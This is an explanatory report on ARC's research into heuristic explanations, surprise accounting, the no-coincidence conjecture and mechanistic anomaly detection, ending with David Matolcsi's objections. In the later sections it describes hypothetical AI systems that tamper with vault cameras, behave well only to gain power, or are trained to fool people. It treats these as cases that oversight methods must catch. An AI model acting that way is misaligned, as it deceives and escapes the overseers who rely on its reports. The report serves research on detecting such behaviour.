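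A heuristic explanation gives the second kind of estimate. It makes a best guess by assuming there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. Unlike a valid proof, the guess may need revision when someone points out more structure. For example, if someone shows that 50 of the parts always move together, the estimated chance of overturning the lead rises to about a half.

Mathematicians often reason this way. They expect 0 to make up a tenth of the digits of π because they know of no reason why it shouldn't, although nobody has proved it. Similarly, when researchers who study circuits find that one curve-detecting neuron excites another, they assume that no undiscovered neuron cancels the effect.

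Such guesses can be hard to change by much. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, and treating those bits as coin flips gives a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶ that they are all zero. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which introduced ARC's approach, it is easy to find arguments that change such an estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but an argument that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major advance in code-breaking. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number. The explanation's estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

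### Counting surprise

Once ARC gives up proof, it needs another way to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Its proposal, surprise accounting, asks how surprising a behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has 1 bit and a one-in-eight event has 3. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

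The first part is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, which grows with every detail that could have been different. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 20 inputs, and the default assumption is that each output is a fair coin flip.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A pattern in the weights that makes each 1 90% likely | 6 | 3 | 9 |
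| A list of the 20 outputs | 20 | 0 | 20 |

(20 × log₂(1/0.9) is about 3.) The list removes all the surprise, but it costs as much as it saves, so it explains nothing.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each take all eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of input values.

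| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible input combinations, so noticing that the final gate is an OR gives each output a 75% chance of being TRUE. The NOT gates make the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which raises that chance to about 78%. The last pattern is that the bottom half is always the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the output is too.

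The third row shows a risk of searching for explanations one step at a time. Noticing the NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more than that, so this step looks almost worthless, even though the complete explanation depends on it.

ARC can be fairly sure that 23 bits is the best possible total because its researcher generated the top half at random, then copied and negated it to make the bottom half. Nobody has this kind of assurance about the best possible total for a trained network.

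### Low totals and real causes

A false account can greatly reduce the surprise. The lender's model refused 500 of 1,000 applicants, so treating each decision as a coin flip gives 1,000 bits. An account that cites income and gives each of its predictions a 95% chance leaves about 286 bits. Even if it takes 50 bits to state, it reduces the total by more than 600 bits, although the model never uses income. The true account, which cites the district, leaves no surprise, but it can score best only if somebody thinks of it.

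ARC can reply that a heuristic explanation has to derive its estimates from the network itself, and nothing in the lender's weights leads from income to a refusal. A comment on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* makes a similar point about the circuit. Minimum description length, a standard statistical method, selects the simplest model of the data, so it would replace the circuit with one that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting has to explain the actual circuit, which rules out substitutes like this one, however well they predict the output.

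The requirement makes a low total much better evidence that the explanation cites the real causes, but not proof. The number of bits needed to state an explanation depends on the language. In a language with a single symbol for "carries digits", carrying would take few bits to state. Redundant networks, like the one that computed exclusive-or, could also have several explanations with the same total.

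The total also covers a whole set of outputs. If a model estimates nearly all its sums, an explanation that describes estimation could have a low total even though the model retrieved a memorized answer for 27 + 64.

Surprise accounting does at least treat memorisation fairly, because it gives an explanation no extra credit for elegance. If a network has memorised some facts, there may be no explanation with a lower total surprise than a table of those facts, and ARC then accepts the table as good enough.

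### Outrageous coincidences

Surprise accounting would be of little use if networks did surprising things for no reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, for example, there ought to be an explanation that people could understand. ARC's 2025 post turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

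The circuits take in 3n bits and put out 3n bits, and they are reversible, which means that different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a circuit that scrambled its input at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none of them does is

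(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have this property, for obvious reasons. A circuit that flips every bit, for instance, turns the final zeros into ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a program V that reads a circuit along with some advice, and then accepts or rejects. V has to be fast, in the sense that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. It also has to meet two conditions:

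1. For every circuit with the property, there is some reasonably short advice that makes V accept. (The advice can also grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.)
2. For 99% of random circuits, no such advice exists.

The advice serves as the explanation, but it isn't a proof, because V may accept a few circuits that lack the property. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

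ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. This didn't work, partly because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. That check needs no advice and doesn't show why the circuit behaves that way.

Researchers elsewhere have taken up the conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) states a version for neural networks but does not claim that it is true or false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This gives sceptics more ways to challenge the conjecture, since refuting any of those versions would show that the conjecture or the assumption is false.

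The conjecture implies that suitable advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. ARC also concedes that the advice might satisfy V without describing the circuit's structure in any natural sense. So the conjecture could be true without yielding what this report calls genuine explanations.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical standard. People usually estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that, with the right explanation, a program should be able to estimate the average at least as accurately for the same amount of computing. This is the matching sampling principle. The explanation can be no longer than roughly the size of the network, and in the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the program must achieve

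(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

For example, with 100 runs, ε is 0.1 and the squared error can be at most a hundredth of the variance, which is the average squared error from sampling.

The program must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of the term. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by one of its researchers, gives the rough rule that a mechanistic program never assumes unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour it has seen. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on the 100 inputs that the program tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic program would put it at 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs with the rest. If the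 true average is 1, this estimate is badly wrong, which shows that the explanation has left out something important.

The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply state the average. ARC closed it by requiring good answers to randomly chosen questions about the network. For a model that adds numbers, the program might have to estimate how often the model is right when the first number is, say, 27. Realistic cases would involve far too many questions for the explanation to list all the answers.

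Understanding a network's structure could help most with rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find it. Someone who knows the disaster requires these three failures, and that they are independent, can estimate the chance of each separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

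The main result so far is about networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates a network's average output without running the network. The program keeps summary statistics of each layer's activations, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how these change from one layer to the next. For example, if a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, replacing the negative values with zero gives an average of about 0.4, which can be calculated with calculus instead of samples.

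For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they often took longer to run, because nobody had seriously optimised them for hardware. They also scale less well with depth than sampling does. ARC has since found similar methods for other random problems, described in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, and has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

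This is a real achievement, but it tests only part of the idea. A random network has learned nothing, so there is no structure to point out and the explanation is empty. The result shows that assuming no structure by default can work very well when there is none. Trained networks are much harder. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes one with 432 weights that finds the second-largest number in a list of ten. According to ARC, merely matching sampling on that model would be "a major research breakthrough", and fully understanding it by the standard of surprise accounting would be harder still. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into useful advice.

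### Because of the usual explanation

ARC's third task addresses the question of why a model gave one particular answer more directly than average outputs do. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model nearly always predicts that they will show the diamond, usually because the diamond will still be there, reflecting light into the cameras. One day the model predicts the same picture because a robber will swap the diamond for a fake. This prediction is just as accurate, but it doesn't have the usual explanation.

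Saying that training rewarded accuracy doesn't distinguish the two predictions, because it is true of both. ARC wants an explanation in terms of the weights and the inputs, found from cases without tampering. For a new input, a program would measure how far the output differs from its average and work out how much of that difference this explanation accounts for.

The same test would apply to the sum 27 + 64. If a model usually estimates but has memorized this answer, its output of 91 is correct but doesn't have the usual explanation. ARC suggests practising on cases like these. A language model might write that a character screams because she is frightened, or because she is excited. A square detector might react to a real square, or to four stray lines that happen to form one.

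Nobody knows how to do this in general. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that ARC has mostly set the task aside for now, and that no one has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC's most precise results are therefore about average behaviour, while its account of single outputs is still informal.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had come to doubt that its plans would succeed. ARC has publicised his posts about the obstacles. His biggest worry is about facts that a network picks up from its training data. For example, a language model given "Barack" predicts "Obama". The full explanation would involve the history of the United States, which isn't in the network, so a sensible method has to treat the association as a brute fact. But a method that allows brute facts might also treat "the model behaves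 well whenever we test it" as one, and that is what a safety researcher needs explained.

A related problem is deciding what to spend effort on. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might work out Newton's theory, which played no part in the model's output, and run out of time before finding anything relevant to safety.

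ARC's position has changed since Matolcsi wrote this. It now wants to explain everything purely computational, and to accept facts without explanation only if they are about the data. For example, one should be able to work out from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning. The facts accepted about the data should be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" wouldn't qualify because it is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer expects to choose which behaviours deserve an explanation. A single explanation would cover the structure the model has learned, and the estimating program would handle the unimportant details by spending more time on them.

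*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* defends treating the data differently from the model. Training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has shaped the outside world this way. Samples are therefore a reasonable way to learn how often people ask for help with homework, but not to learn whether the model can be trusted.

This is a good answer to the question of where to draw the line. It also makes the plan more ambitious, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling some computation a brute fact. The answer is hard to test until someone can explain even the model with 432 weights.

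Matolcsi also objects to explanations that rely on someone's competence. People reasonably expect food in a shop because the staff know how to do their jobs. But the explanation "the AI system guarding the diamond is good at making the cameras show a diamond" would be equally true whether the system protected the diamond or tampered with the cameras. ARC needs to allow some such explanations, since the world is full of people pursuing goals, and Matolcsi never saw a clear rule for how many to allow.

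Matolcsi's doubts about the third task seem even harder to answer. If a robber used an unfamiliar drill and the system stopped him in a new way, the diamond would be safe for an unusual reason, and the method might raise a false alarm. But a system that had always behaved well in order to gain power might also betray people to gain power, and its betrayal would then have the usual explanation. ARC agrees that false alarms are a problem, though Matolcsi expects them to be more common than his former colleagues do.

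He thinks the full plan has roughly zero chance of working, and reports that people at ARC usually put the chance at 10% to 20%. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding explanations is practical for neural networks.

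### Explanations nobody can read

ARC expects that its explanations could be as large and incomprehensible as the networks they explain. This might seem to defeat the purpose, since the record of every multiplication behind the answer 91 was also complete but useless as an explanation.

The record describes only one run, but ARC's explanation would have to help a program answer many questions about what the network does, using less computation than running the network. This is close to Woodward's requirement that an explanation show what would have happened if things had been different. If ARC's explanation did this by correctly describing what the outputs depend on, it would be reasonable to call it genuine even if nobody could read it, because an explanation can be true without suiting its audience.

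But someone who asks why the model answered 91 would still not understand the answer. They would need another program to extract a short reply, such as "it estimated", and that reply could be false even if the large explanation was true.

They would also have to take a lot on trust, because ARC doesn't require the estimating program to check that the explanation describes the network correctly. ARC hopes instead to build the explanation alongside the network during training, and to judge the method by how accurate its estimates are. Accurate estimates would be good evidence, but false explanations can also predict well. The requirement that the program be mechanistic is supposed to exclude those explanations, but it is the part of the definition that ARC has not yet stated mathematically.
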